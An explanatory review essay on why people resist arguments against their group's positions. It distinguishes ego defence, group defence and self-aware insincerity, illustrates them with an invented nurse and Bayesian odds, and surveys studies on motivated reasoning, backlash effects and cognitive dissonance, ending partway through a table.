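# Why people defend their group's positions against disconfirming arguments: ego defence, group defence and self-aware insincerity

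## Three reasons for defending a group's position

Members of political parties, professions, movements and churches often reject good arguments against their group's positions. Social psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly in research on how attitudes change, and political scientists and legal scholars have since begun studying it too. A group position is a claim that a group expects its members to hold, or at least to say. A disconfirming argument is evidence or reasoning that, if accepted, should lower a person's confidence in a claim.

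People who reject an argument against their group's position may be protecting a flattering view of themselves, protecting the group or their place in it, or saying something they do not believe. This division is a convenient way to organize research that goes by other names, and it is not standard in any field.

An invented case shows the difference. A nurse in a small town has joined a campaign to keep a unit open at the local hospital. The campaign's central claim is that patients are safer if the unit stays. A colleague shows her a large, careful study of regions where hospitals merged such units. The study found that patients did better after a merger. When someone asks about it at the next campaign meeting, she answers that the study is flawed because the hospitals in it were nothing like theirs.

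Suppose she has told patients, her family and the local paper for years that the unit saves lives, and she thinks of herself as someone who knows good care when she sees it. If the study is right, she was wrong about something she is supposed to be good at. So she reads it for weaknesses, notices that the hospitals were larger than hers, and stops looking, sincerely convinced by that objection. This is **ego defence**, which means resisting an argument because accepting it would hurt one's view of oneself as competent, consistent or good.

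Now suppose that she has little pride at stake but is thinking of her fellow campaigners, who have given up their weekends for this. A concession, especially from a nurse, would look to them like desertion or like help for the managers who want the closure. The Dispatch's *How Tribalism Keeps People From Conceding Reality*, a commentary on American politics, also describes the fears that opponents will use any concession and that it will alienate allies. **Group defence** is resisting an argument to keep one's standing in the group or to protect the group's reputation or interests.

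In the last version, she reads the study twice, accepts it, and concludes that a merger would probably be better for patients. She still calls the study flawed at the meeting. This is **self-aware insincerity**, which means defending a position while knowing that one doesn't believe it, or defending it with arguments one knows are bad.

She might also have a point. Her town could be an hour from the next hospital, and the study could cover only cities. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), Kunda recalls that critics in the 1970s could explain every experiment on the subject without motives, by arguing that people reached flattering conclusions because these seemed more plausible given what they already believed. A nurse with twenty years on the ward also has expectations, and one study need not overturn them. Rejecting a good argument is therefore not by itself a sign of defence.

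### What she protects, and whether she knows it

The cases differ in what the person is protecting, which may be her view of herself, her standing in the group, or the group itself. They also differ in whether she knows she is protecting it. Each of the three can occur with or without that awareness, so the nurse could be in any of six situations.

| What she protects | She does not notice | She knows |
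|---|---|---|
| Her view of herself | She looks only for flaws, finds one and is convinced | She leaves the study unread because she expects it to make her feel a fool |
| Her standing among the campaigners | The study strikes her as weak because everyone she likes thinks so | She accepts the study and disputes it so as not to lose her friends |
| The campaign | Every caveat in the study looks decisive to her because so much depends on the unit | She accepts the study and disputes it so that the managers cannot quote her |

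Group defence appears in both columns because it can happen with or without calculation. Sometimes people consider what others will think of them or how the other side might use what they say. But Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people judge contested facts, argues in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that needs and goals can also steer people unconsciously, in careful analysis as well as in gut reactions. Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence in a way that favours a wanted conclusion, usually without noticing. Kahan calls it identity-protective cognition when it keeps a person's beliefs in line with those of a group the person depends on.

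One simple way to defend a group's position is to switch between the shortcuts used to judge sources. *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing* (Chaiken and Ledgerwood, 2012) describes someone who relies on the rule that experts know best when an expert supports her values and social identity, but on the rule that outsiders are not to be trusted when the expert threatens them. Each rule is reasonable in some situations. The bias lies in how she chooses between them, and she may not notice that she is choosing. If the study had favoured small units, the nurse might have opened the meeting with the researchers' credentials.

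Deliberate ego defence is harder to picture, because someone who has already admitted to herself that she was wrong has lost the thing she would be protecting. Before that point, she can deliberately avoid the evidence, as the nurse does when she leaves the study unread. This is not insincere, since she has not yet formed the belief she is avoiding. A private change of mind does not affect her standing in the group, which depends on what other people see and hear, or the campaign's chances. She can therefore defend either of them while knowing that she no longer believes the group's position.

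The three kinds therefore overlap. A nurse who accepts the study but disputes it to help the campaign is engaged in both group defence and self-aware insincerity. "Group defence" describes her reason, while "self-aware insincerity" describes her knowledge that what she says is false. People are not always insincere for a group's sake, however, since a press officer employed by the campaign could make the same speech for the salary.

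### Belief and assertion, motive and justification

The nurse's belief is what she takes to be true, and her assertion is what she says at the meeting. The two match when she defends her pride without noticing, but not when she is insincere. Survey researchers have tried to measure how often members of the public assert things they don't believe.

Asking her again in private, where no campaigner can hear, may not show whether the group influenced her claim. Social psychologists long reasoned that if someone repeated a claim in private, the group was probably not responsible for it, but Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, a review of research on persuasion and social influence, found this test unreliable. Much of the evidence comes from experiments in the style of Solomon Asch, in which a participant hears other people give plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines before answering.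 A synthesis of 97 such studies found no more agreement with the wrong answers in public than in private. Wood interprets this as a sign that social pressure had shaped the private answers as well.

Part of this may have a more ordinary cause, which Wood also raises. Participants often answer in public first and in private afterwards, and people tend to stick to what they have said. Even so, if the nurse says the same thing at home, she may well believe it, but the campaign may still be the reason she does. If she says something different at home, her statement at the meeting did not match her belief, but the mismatch does not show whether she was protecting her friends, her cause or her own comfort.

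The nurse's motive for resisting the study is also distinct from her justification, which is the reason she gives. *The role of stereotyping in system-justification and the production of false consciousness* (Jost and Banaji, 1994) uses "justification" for an idea that lends legitimacy or support to another idea or to some behaviour. The nurse's remark that the hospitals were nothing like hers is a justification in this sense. Whether the remark is true does not depend on her motive, so showing that she is proud or loyal does not answer it.

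Kunda argues that people who want to reach a certain conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accept the conclusion only if they can. They search memory for supporting facts and rules, without realising that they would have found different ones if they had wanted a different conclusion. Someone who cannot build a respectable case often has to accept the unwelcome conclusion, and Kunda notes that people do seem to give way to strong arguments against their own views.

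An insincere speaker can use weaker arguments. A nurse who is protecting her pride needs an argument that she herself finds respectable. If she has already accepted the study, she needs only one that will hold up until the meeting ends. A sound rebuttal may therefore change the mind of someone who is fooling herself, but an insincere speaker would learn nothing new from it.

### Earlier classifications

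Researchers have been sorting these motives since at least 1960, when the psychologist Daniel Katz proposed that attitudes serve different functions for the people who hold them. Some help people gain rewards and avoid harm, some help them make sense of the world, some express their values, and some are ego-defensive, shielding them from unpleasant truths. Katz wanted the theory to be of practical use, since an argument should work better if it addresses the function the attitude serves.

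Carpenter, Boster and Andrews (2013), in *Functional Attitude Theory*, point out that Katz had no separate function for getting on with other people. Smith, Bruner and White included one, which they called social adjustment, in the list they arrived at in 1956 after long interviews with ten men about the Soviet Union. They and Katz all accepted that one attitude could serve several functions at once, as the nurse's surely might.

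Researchers then largely neglected the approach for about two decades. Herek (1986), in *The Instrumentality of Attitudes*, attributes this to the lack of a good way to find out which function an attitude served. Early studies mostly inferred the function from personality tests, assuming that a defensive person's attitudes are all defensive. Herek instead asked heterosexual people to write short essays explaining their attitudes to lesbians and gay men, sorted the themes, and built a questionnaire from the results. The questionnaire separated people whose attitude expressed values central to their sense of self from people whose attitude helped them win acceptance from those who mattered to them. This is close to the distinction between self and standing, and is some evidence that researchers can measure it. However, the attitudes were about a category of people, not a disputed fact that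 a study might settle.

Kunda's own division is coarser, with only two kinds of goal. People with accuracy goals want whatever answer is correct, and people with directional goals want a particular answer. Pride and loyalty both count as directional. In a recent review, *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) argue that someone can badly want the truth and also badly want it to come out a certain way, so the two kinds of goal are not opposite ends of a scale. The nurse, who cares about patients, probably wants both.

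*Beyond accuracy*, by the social psychologist Shelly Chaiken with Giner-Sorolla and Chen (1996), divides directional motivation into a defence motive and an impression motive, alongside the accuracy motive. Chaiken and Ledgerwood explain that defence motivation is a wish to confirm positions that matter to oneself, and impression motivation is a wish to express views that others will find acceptable. Wood describes an experiment by Lundgren and Prislin that compared the three motives using the same material. Participants who wanted to be accurate chose arguments from both sides of an issue. Those defending their own position chose arguments that supported it, and those hoping to please a discussion partner chose arguments that suited the partner's view. The last group still took the partner's side when they later gave their opinions privately.

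Jost and Banaji distinguished stereotypes that protect a person's own position or conduct (ego-justification) from those that protect the group's (group-justification). They added a third category, system-justification, in which people uphold existing social arrangements even against their own and their group's interests. Their main evidence was that members of disadvantaged groups often accept unflattering stereotypes of themselves.

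The division into ego defence, group defence and self-aware insincerity borrows from all of these schemes but differs from them mainly in how it treats awareness. In Kunda's account, people do not notice their own bias. Chaiken and Ledgerwood hold that people are largely unaware of the biases that defence and impression motives produce. Jost and Banaji allow that justification can work unconsciously. None of these schemes has a separate category for someone who has weighed the evidence fairly, reached an unwelcome conclusion and argues against it anyway.

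Group defence also spans two of Chaiken's categories. The defence motive covers protecting a social identity as well as one's pride, while the impression motive covers fitting in with other people. The nurse's concern for the campaign would fall under the first, and her concern for her friends' good opinion under the second. System-justification does not count as group defence, because a person who defends the existing order may be working against her own group. One example would be a colleague on the same ward who thinks the managers must know best.

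A more serious objection is that self and group may not be separate. Jost, in *Précis for A Theory of System Justification*, calls the in-group an extended ego. *Why Arguments (Almost) Never Work*, on the Blog of the APA, summarises a list by the writer Julia Galef in which belonging to a group and looking good to others are both forms of ego defence. Hutmacher and colleagues consider the still broader view that a wish biases reasoning only to the extent that it involves a person's self-concept. On that view, even a coffee drinker who disputes a study on the harms of coffee is defending their self-concept.

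Hutmacher and colleagues leave the matter open, but the distinction is worth keeping for now because it affects how to persuade someone. A nurse who is protecting her pride needs a way to admit she was wrong without feeling foolish. If she is worried about how her friends will react, it may help more to talk to her in private, or for a respected campaigner to concede the point first. It is hard to tell which motive a person has, though. The same review quotes the political scientists Bayes and Druckman, who observed in 2021 that little research tests which directional motive is operating in a given case, or when.

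## How a wanted conclusion changes the weight of evidence

The nurse protecting her pride and the nurse protecting her friendships may both give the study less weight than it deserves. Simple arithmetic makes this easier to describe.

A prior is how probable a person thinks a claim is before she sees a new piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the weight of that evidence, meaning how many times more probable it is if the claim is true than if the claim is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, connects the two when the beliefs are written as odds:

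prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

Suppose the nurse puts the odds that a merger would help patients at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. She judges the study's result six times as likely if mergers help as if they don't, so her odds become 6 to 4, or 60%, and she should change her mind. A colleague who starts at 1 to 50 and gives the study the same weight ends at 6 to 50, about 11%. He has taken full account of the study and still thinks the merger is a bad idea.

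The formula covers only the multiplication, so people have to get the likelihood ratio from somewhere else. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, compares four processes that differ in where it comes from. In truth-seeking updating, a person bases the ratio on standards that do not depend on what she already believes or wants, such as how many hospitals the researchers covered. In confirmation bias, she bases it on her prior, so she judges a study weak if it contradicts her. In politically motivated reasoning, she bases it on how accepting the study would affect her fit with her group. Ego defence works the same way, but the goal is to keep a positive view of oneself, which Kahan lists among the goals that can bias reasoning like this.

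Kahan's remaining process resembles confirmation bias but has a different cause. The nurse's loyalty led her to believe that small units are safer, and the same loyalty, rather than that belief, now makes her doubt the study. Researchers can distinguish the two processes by changing what the evidence means for the group, which should affect people's judgements only if loyalty is shaping them. They can also ask about an unfamiliar issue on which nobody has a prior belief. Kahan reports experiments of both kinds whose results fit the loyalty account.

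Someone who based the likelihood ratio, the weight she gives new evidence, entirely on her prior beliefs would never change her mind, whatever the evidence. Kahan adds in *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm* that a person who mixes her prior with independent standards will get to the truth eventually, but more slowly.

### Six imaginary people

Kahan imagines an experiment to show how easily researchers can misinterpret resistance to evidence. A researcher asks three Democrats and three Republicans how probable it is that humans are the main cause of global warming, gives them a study supporting the claim, and asks again. Without letting politics affect their judgement, all six consider the study's result three times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false.

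| Person | Odds before | Weight on first reading | Weight in the experiment | Odds after | Probability before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donny (Democrat) | 2 : 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 : 1 | 67%, 86% |
| Dave (Democrat) | 10 : 1 | 3 | 3 | 30 : 1 | 91%, 97% |
| Daphne (Democrat) | 0.5 : 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 : 1 | 33%, 60% |
| Rita (Republican) | 0.01 : 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.03 : 1 | 1%, 3% |
| Ron (Republican) | 0.1 : 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 : 1 | 9%, 9% |
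| Rose (Republican) | 2 : 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 : 1 | 67%, 67% |

The Democrats' average rises from 64% to 81%, while the Republicans' stays at about 26%, so the gap between the parties grows from 38 points to 55. All three Democrats now think the claim more likely than not, up from two, while Rose is still the only Republican who does. A researcher who saw only these figures might well report partisan resistance.

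Part of the explanation is that people started with different odds. Daphne and Rita both triple their odds, which takes Daphne past 50% but Rita only from 1% to 3%. The other part is that Ron and Rose had come across the study before the experiment. They gave it a weight of 3 then, so their starting odds already include it. Counting it twice would be a mistake, so they now give it a weight of 1 and their odds don't change.

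Kahan concludes that researchers cannot infer motivated reasoning from people keeping their opinions or from two camps ending up further apart. He also rejects experiments that give each side a different piece of unwelcome evidence, because nobody knows whether the two pieces are equally strong.

### The capital punishment experiment

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, avoided that last problem by giving both sides the same material. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so that neither finding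 had the better method behind it.

Supporters of the death penalty rated how well the researchers had done each study on a scale from −8 to 8, giving the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. Lord and his co-authors called this biased assimilation. At the end, supporters said they had moved 1.5 points further in favour of the death penalty, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points further against it.

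However, when the students had seen only a card with each study's result, both sides reported moving in the direction the result pointed, though not always by much. Opponents of the death penalty, for instance, reported shifting 0.4 points towards it after seeing the pro-deterrence result. They reported a shift in the opposite direction only after reading about the study's methods, the criticisms and the replies. The extra detail may have given them something to object to.

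Critics have mostly attacked the conclusion that mixed evidence drives people apart. The students judged their own change of opinion, and nobody compared their opinions before and after. Kahan adds that they had just stated their views, and may have denied any influence so as not to seem ill-informed. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found that people reported becoming more extreme about capital punishment. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, distinguished between people who moved from a moderate position to an extreme one and people who began neutral and formed a view. They found that the first kind of change happens, but infrequently.

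A more basic problem is that the original experiment had no control group. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated it with 118 people online and got very similar results. Each side rated the study that supported its view two to four points higher and said it had moved further towards its own position. Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned other participants to read different mixtures of favourable, unfavourable and inconclusive studies. Comparing these groups showed that supporters and opponents had both moved in the direction of the evidence. People do seem to rate unwelcome studies lower, but the 1979 design could not show that reading them hardened anyone's view.

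### Where the bias can get in

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, aimed to measure opinion change directly and observe how it happened. They ran two experiments with 126 and 136 students from political science courses at Stony Brook University. The students answered six questions on affirmative action or gun control before and after each task, whereas many earlier researchers had used only one question. Taber and Lodge told the students to be even-handed because they would have to explain the issue to other students.

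In one task, the students could open and read eight of sixteen hidden arguments on a screen, each labelled with its source, such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party. The most politically knowledgeable students took 70 to 75% of their arguments from their own side. For example, knowledgeable opponents of stricter gun control opened about six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the opposition.

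In the other task, everyone rated the same eight arguments, four on each side. On average, students spent only a second or two longer on the arguments they disagreed with. Those with strong views or a lot of political knowledge spent four to seven seconds longer, an increase of 25 to 50%. When students in the second experiment wrote down their thoughts, they wrote more about the unwelcome arguments, and almost all of it was criticism. Edwards and Smith (1996) also looked for the mechanism behind such ratings, starting from the suggestion that people accept arguments they agree with at face value and examine the others.

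This time a direct measure did show opinions becoming more extreme, by about 27% among the most knowledgeable students who rated the affirmative action arguments. Polarization occurred among students who had rated the arguments most lopsidedly, but not among the more even-handed ones. Students with weak views and little knowledge showed little or no bias, which Taber and Lodge attributed to a lack of motivation and knowledge to argue back, not to greater fairness.

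Hutmacher and colleagues review how far such patterns hold across the wider literature. People generally prefer to read what agrees with them, and researchers have found the same preference in clinical psychologists making diagnoses. Results vary widely between studies, partly because people sometimes read the other side to monitor it. Memory appears to matter less. On average, people remember information that agrees with their views only slightly better, perhaps because those who expect an argument have good reason to remember what their opponents will say.

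Bias shows most clearly in how people evaluate evidence. They may examine evidence they dislike more closely, as the reading times suggest, or they may change their standard, much as the nurse might switch between rules for judging experts. In an example from Hutmacher and colleagues, someone compares a disliked politician with how politicians ought to behave, and a favourite with how other politicians actually behave.

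Doubting the source lets people avoid examining the argument. Kahan and co-workers found that Americans judged a scientist's expertise by whether the scientist took the position common in their own cultural group. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models the process formally. A person who wants to think well of a politician can reconcile that wish with bad press by lowering her opinion of the newspapers.

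Researchers disagree about whether the last step, revising the belief, is also biased. Some have found that people adjust their beliefs more after welcome news than after unwelcome news, but critics suspect that the design of those experiments produces the difference. Others hold that belief follows automatically once someone has weighed the evidence, which would mean that all of the distortion happens earlier, when people choose and weigh evidence.

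### Resistance without a motive

Taber and Lodge themselves allow that some of this behaviour may be reasonable. The rival explanation, which critics were already offering in the 1970s, doesn't assume that people want to reach a particular conclusion. In its current form, people resist disconfirming arguments because they start from different priors and trust different sources, though all of them are trying to get the answer right.

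The odds formula shows that distrust of a source can weaken evidence even when the reader has no preferred conclusion. Suppose an honest research team has a 90% chance of reporting that mergers help if they do, and a 30% chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is 3. Now suppose the nurse thinks there is an even chance that the hospital's managers bought the study and would have got that result whatever the truth. The two probabilities become 95% and 65%, and the ratio falls to about 1.5.

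With the same numbers, readers can give low marks to unwelcome studies. Suppose two readers both start with even odds that the managers bought the study, but one believes at 10 to 1 that mergers help and the other believes at 10 to 1 that they do not. After reading the study, the believer puts the chance that it was bought at 54%, while the sceptic puts it at 74%, because the sceptic thinks an honest team would rarely get such a result. Yet both raise their odds that mergers help by the same factor of about 1.5. A person can therefore think less of a study because she dislikes its conclusion, or merely because she finds the conclusion improbable, and in the latter case she can still move towards it. This would account for the combination that Guess and Coppock found.

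Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, apply this reasoning to research on global warming. In their model, a person starts with a best guess, has some confidence in it, and judges how credible the new information is. Her revised guess falls between the old guess and the new information, closer to whichever she trusts more. One climate sceptic may reject a scientific report because it threatens a belief he wants to keep. Another may reject it because he has little trust in scientists, and accept an article calling climate change a hoax because he trusts the news outlet. Both end up with the same belief and would give the same answers in a survey.

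Druckman and McGrath also think that researchers have misjudged their participants. A researcher who finds a scientific body credible may assume that everyone does, and then treat rejection of its evidence as proof of some motive other than truth. Druckman and McGrath argue that there is little clear evidence either way about whether motivated reasoning shapes views on climate change, not that such reasoning is rare. The motive matters in practice because people who want the truth need evidence from a source they trust, but that evidence may do little for people who want a particular answer.

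Better experiments may not solve this problem. Little's *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* models people who want to be accurate but also want to reach a certain conclusion. For every such person, there could be another who has no such wish, starts from a different prior, and holds the same beliefs after any piece of evidence. Under that model, researchers cannot detect a motive by comparing how Democrats and Republicans react to the same information, even over time. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, similarly argue that people who evaluate evidence without bias could polarize as the Stanford students seemed to.

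Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, tested the version of the motivated account in which people use careful thought to defend their party's position. They showed Americans six arguments for or against human-caused warming. Some participants could take their time, while others had 28 seconds per argument and had to remember a pattern of dots while reading, which left little room for careful thought. The researchers also measured each person's existing beliefs about the climate. This matters because party and belief were only moderately related, with correlations of 0.34 and 0.44 in the two studies, and a majority of Republicans accepted human-caused warming.

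Bago and his co-authors found that extra thought strengthened the influence of prior beliefs, but not the influence of party once they took those beliefs into account. Given time, people who doubted human-caused warming agreed more with the arguments against it, and people who accepted it agreed less. The same split appeared among Republicans alone. The researchers found no effect of extra thought on agreement with arguments for human-caused warming, possibly because participants had heard most of them before.

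*Bayesian or biased?*, by Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, compared what participants believed after seeing evidence with what an unbiased Bayesian would believe. More analytic thinkers came closer to this benchmark, and the study found little evidence that analytic thinking increased political bias.

Bago and colleagues acknowledge limits to their climate experiment. Their results would look the same if people were rationalizing beliefs they did not want to give up, although they consider an honest effort at accuracy the simpler explanation. Party also had its own effect on how people judged the arguments, and extra thought did not change that effect. Loyalty may have shaped people's priors long before the experiment, as in Kahan's account of false confirmation bias. If so, holding priors constant also removes part of loyalty's effect.

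A similar doubt applies to trust. The nurse's suspicion of the managers might rest on years of dealing with them, or she might have become suspicious when the study came out. In the second case, the rival explanation describes her reasoning correctly from that point on, but her motive had already influenced whom she trusted. Hutmacher and colleagues similarly argue that it is reasonable to weigh new evidence against old beliefs if those beliefs were formed reasonably, and that people have some choice about which sources to trust.

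### Designs that separate the two

Hutmacher and colleagues identify three open questions in the field: what triggers motivated reasoning, which mental processes carry it out, and how a wanted conclusion changes the weight of evidence. In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola reports that scholars now mostly agree that a proper test must change the motive while holding everything else constant, and argues that nobody has yet done this cleanly.

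In Kahan's preferred design, everyone sees the same evidence, and the experimenter changes only what it appears to mean for their group. If people then weigh it differently, the quality of the evidence cannot be the reason. This rules out much of the ordinary explanation that people are relying on their prior beliefs, but what they are told about the evidence may also be informative. For example, someone told what a filmed protest is about might have honest expectations about how that sort of protester behaves, and a film is often ambiguous enough for those expectations to affect how they interpret it.

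Another approach is to tell people what to aim for. Druckman and McGrath describe an experiment by Bolsen and colleagues on an American energy law. Participants read about the law with a Democratic endorsement, a Republican endorsement or none. Some were told they would have to justify their party affiliation, some were told they would have to justify their position on the law, and some were told neither. Those who had to justify their position on the law ignored the endorsements. The others supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed it when the other party did. This is good evidence that goals matter, although people who expect to justify their party affiliation might support the party's position without believing in it.

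Experimenters can also hide a study's result from some of the people judging its methods. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that did this with a fictitious study, after asking participants what they believed about a policy and what they wanted. Beliefs and wishes both contributed to biased judgements. The two are still hard to separate, since people may believe something because they want it, or want it because they believe it.

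Economists have found a way to separate the effect of wishes from that of prior beliefs. They ask a participant to estimate a figure, such as the crime rate, so that she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower. She then receives a message that the figure is higher or lower than her estimate, and judges whether the source is reliable. Because she thought both messages equally likely to be true, the direction of the message gives her no reason to trust or distrust the source. If she trusts the message more when it suits her politics, her prior beliefs cannot explain why. Participants did this on topics including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws. This is probably the best evidence that a wish can by itself change the weight people give to evidence.

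Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the order of information to test for motivated reasoning. A Bayesian reaches the same conclusion in any order, because multiplying the odds by 3 and then by 2 gives the same result as multiplying by 2 and then by 3. But if learning that their party supports a measure makes people want to support it, those who learn this early should interpret the other information differently from those who learn it late. Little and Nunnari tested this with real endorsements of ballot propositions, varying both which party's endorsement people saw and when they saw it.

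### How far arguments usually move people

Some researchers have suspected that arguments against a belief can strengthen it. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some conservatives who read a correction about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq came to believe more strongly that the weapons had existed. This became known as the backfire effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later looked for it across a wide range of political issues and found that people almost always moved towards the correct information.

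Guess and Coppock also found almost no sign of it in three experiments with roughly 2,100, 1,200 and 700 participants. In one, people watched videos for or against raising the minimum wage and then named the minimum wage they would choose. Republicans who saw the case for an increase raised their figure by about 80 cents, and Democrats who saw the case against lowered theirs by about $1.40. People who had started with extreme positions also moved in the direction of the video. The parties still disagreed afterwards, just as Daphne and Rita would remain far apart after tripling their odds.

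Opinions on the death penalty moved less than beliefs about deterrence. Each study finding that executions do not deter murder lowered conservatives' belief in deterrence by about half a point on a seven-point scale, and each study finding that they do deter it raised liberals' belief by about 0.3 points. But liberals' support for the death penalty hardly changed. Someone can accept that executions deter murder and still oppose them for other reasons.

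In the gun control experiment, the invented evidence had little effect in either direction. There was a hint of backlash among people who considered the issue unimportant, who became slightly more favourable to gun control on one measure after reading evidence against it. This result was weak and disappeared once Guess and Coppock corrected for the number of comparisons they had made. A theory of defence would instead predict backlash among the people who care most.

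Some exceptions remain. Druckman and McGrath cite an experiment by Zhou, who gave Republicans one of eight messages urging more government action on climate change. None raised support, and three lowered it. People could be generating counterarguments in such cases, as the Stony Brook students did. But a Republican who hears a Democratic politician appeal to Democrats might reasonably infer that the proposal is bad for people like him. Nearly all the reported backlash on climate is in policy preferences rather than factual beliefs, and respondents who think politicians read polls have a reason to overstate their preferences.

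It is less certain how much evidence it takes to change the mind of someone defending a position. Hutmacher and colleagues cite work by Redlawsk and others suggesting that people who want to keep a view may hold on to it for a while, then give it up once contrary evidence makes it too implausible. A survey experiment that presents a single message would probably miss this change, because it ends before enough evidence can build up.

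## Ego defence: protecting one's view of oneself

A study of how hospital mergers affect patients threatens the nurse who reads it only because of what she would have to conclude about herself if the study were right.

She has made the campaign's claim her own, so if the claim is false, she was wrong. Being wrong hurts when the mistake counts against something she values in herself. Most people can learn without distress that they had the wrong date for a battle, but judging good care is her job, so she may feel foolish. She has always told younger colleagues to follow the evidence, so she may also feel like a hypocrite. And if she urged patients to fight for a unit where they were less safe, she helped to put them at risk.

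What she has already done for the campaign makes this worse. If she has spoken at rallies, written to the local paper and given up her holidays, admitting a mistake also means explaining to herself why she did all that. Someone who only signed a petition could shrug the mistake off more easily. Her sacrifices make it more painful to find out that the claim is false, though they don't make it any more likely to be true. Researchers have to be careful about attributing resistance to these sacrifices, because people who give up a lot for a cause usually believed in it strongly beforehand, and that belief would also make them hard to persuade.

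Public commitment also gives her a reason to fear other people's reactions, since anyone who heard her speak can hold her to what she said. She has no such reason if she changes her mind privately, so any reluctance to do so would come from her opinion of herself.

### News about oneself

Economists have studied something close to this private reluctance in experiments where people learn how well they did on a test and no group position is at stake.

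High self-ratings alone don't show that people are biased. In a survey that Ola Svenson published in 1981, 88% of American drivers considered themselves safer than the median driver, but most drivers could reach that view without bias. Suppose that half of all drivers are safe and never have accidents, and that half of the unsafe ones have had an accident. Three-quarters of drivers then have a clean record, and each of them would be right to put the chance of being a safe driver at two in three. To detect bias, researchers need to know exactly how much each piece of news should change a person's beliefs.

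*Managing Self-Confidence* (Möbius, Niederle and colleagues, 2022) examined how 656 undergraduates revised their beliefs about their performance on an IQ test. The students took the test and estimated the probability that they had scored in the top half. They then received several reports on whether they had, knowing that each report had a 75% chance of being correct, and gave a new estimate after each one. A favourable report is three times as likely for a student in the top half as for one in the bottom half, so its likelihood ratio is 3. An unfavourable report has the same weight in the other direction.

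Suppose a student starts at even odds and receives a good report and then a bad one. Her odds should go to 3 to 1 and then back to even. If she multiplies her odds by only 2 after the good report and divides them by only 1.5 after the bad one, she ends at 4 to 3, or 57%. The students made both of these errors, changing their estimates too little overall and giving good news more weight than bad. Both errors were much smaller in a control experiment where the news had nothing to do with the students' abilities.

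Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, studied people's beliefs about their own beauty and intelligence. They ranked people within small groups and told each person whether they ranked above or below another member. People revised their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news, but after bad news their revisions were much less predictable and did not reflect how strong the news was. Bad news also made them averse to learning more. When the ranking had no personal meaning, people revised their beliefs similarly after good and bad news.

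In *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs*, Zimmermann (2020) gave people feedback on an IQ test and measured their beliefs either straight away or a month later. Bad news lowered people's opinion of their performance at first, but this effect faded, while the effect of good news lasted. Memory seems to be part of the reason. People with poor results were more likely to say they could not recall them, although there were only three things to remember and saying so cost them money (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2024, *Selective Memory Equilibrium*). Zimmermann also found that paying people to be accurate reduced the bias.

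This memory effect is stronger than the slight one Hutmacher and colleagues report for political information, perhaps because people have less need to remember a bad test score than an opponent's argument. But forgetting need not serve a purpose. Conlon offers an explanation based on rehearsal, in which people remember best what they have gone over most often. Someone who enjoys thinking about her successes would then forget her failures without trying to. The evidence is still fairly thin, and Amelio and Zimmermann (2023), in *Motivated Memory in Economics*, call the economics literature on the subject young.

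The finding that people underweight bad news when they first hear it has not always replicated. Seda Ertac reported in 2011 that people gave more weight to bad news about their performance than to good news. Other economists have found similar errors whether or not the news was about the person, which suggests that some of the apparent self-protection is ordinary difficulty in reasoning about probabilities. The experiments differ in what they ask people to estimate and how they deliver the news, and it is unclear which difference matters.

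*Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) describes experiments in which more than 1,500 participants did not trust good news more than bad on subjects such as cancer survival, infant mortality and other people's happiness. The results suggest that merely wanting something to be true has little effect on how people treat news. But the participants had no personal stake in the answers, unlike the nurse who has staked her reputation for good judgement on the hospital unit.

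Her situation is still very different from these experiments. An IQ score reflects directly on the person who took the test, while an argument against a group position reflects on her only indirectly. The participants also hadn't made speeches or lost friends over the answer.

### Cognitive dissonance

Long before these experiments, Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance offered an explanation of how public commitment affects belief. It holds that people feel discomfort when two of their thoughts conflict and try to relieve it, often by changing one of them. Someone who has argued in public for a claim she doubts can't take back what she said, so she may relieve the discomfort by coming to believe the claim.

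In the standard experiment, called induced compliance, researchers ask students to write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some students are told to write it, while others are told they can refuse. Students who believe they chose freely have no outside excuse for what they wrote, so according to the usual version of dissonance theory they should feel more dissonance and shift their views further towards the position they defended.

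Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They modelled it on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper that had only ten people in each group. Students who had a choice felt freer to refuse, rating their freedom at 6.5 out of 9, compared with 4.4 for those told to write.

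| What students did | Average shift towards the unpopular policy, on a nine-point scale |
|---|---|
| Argued for it, free to refuse | 1.00 |
| Argued for it, told to write | 0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies, free to refuse | 0.47 |

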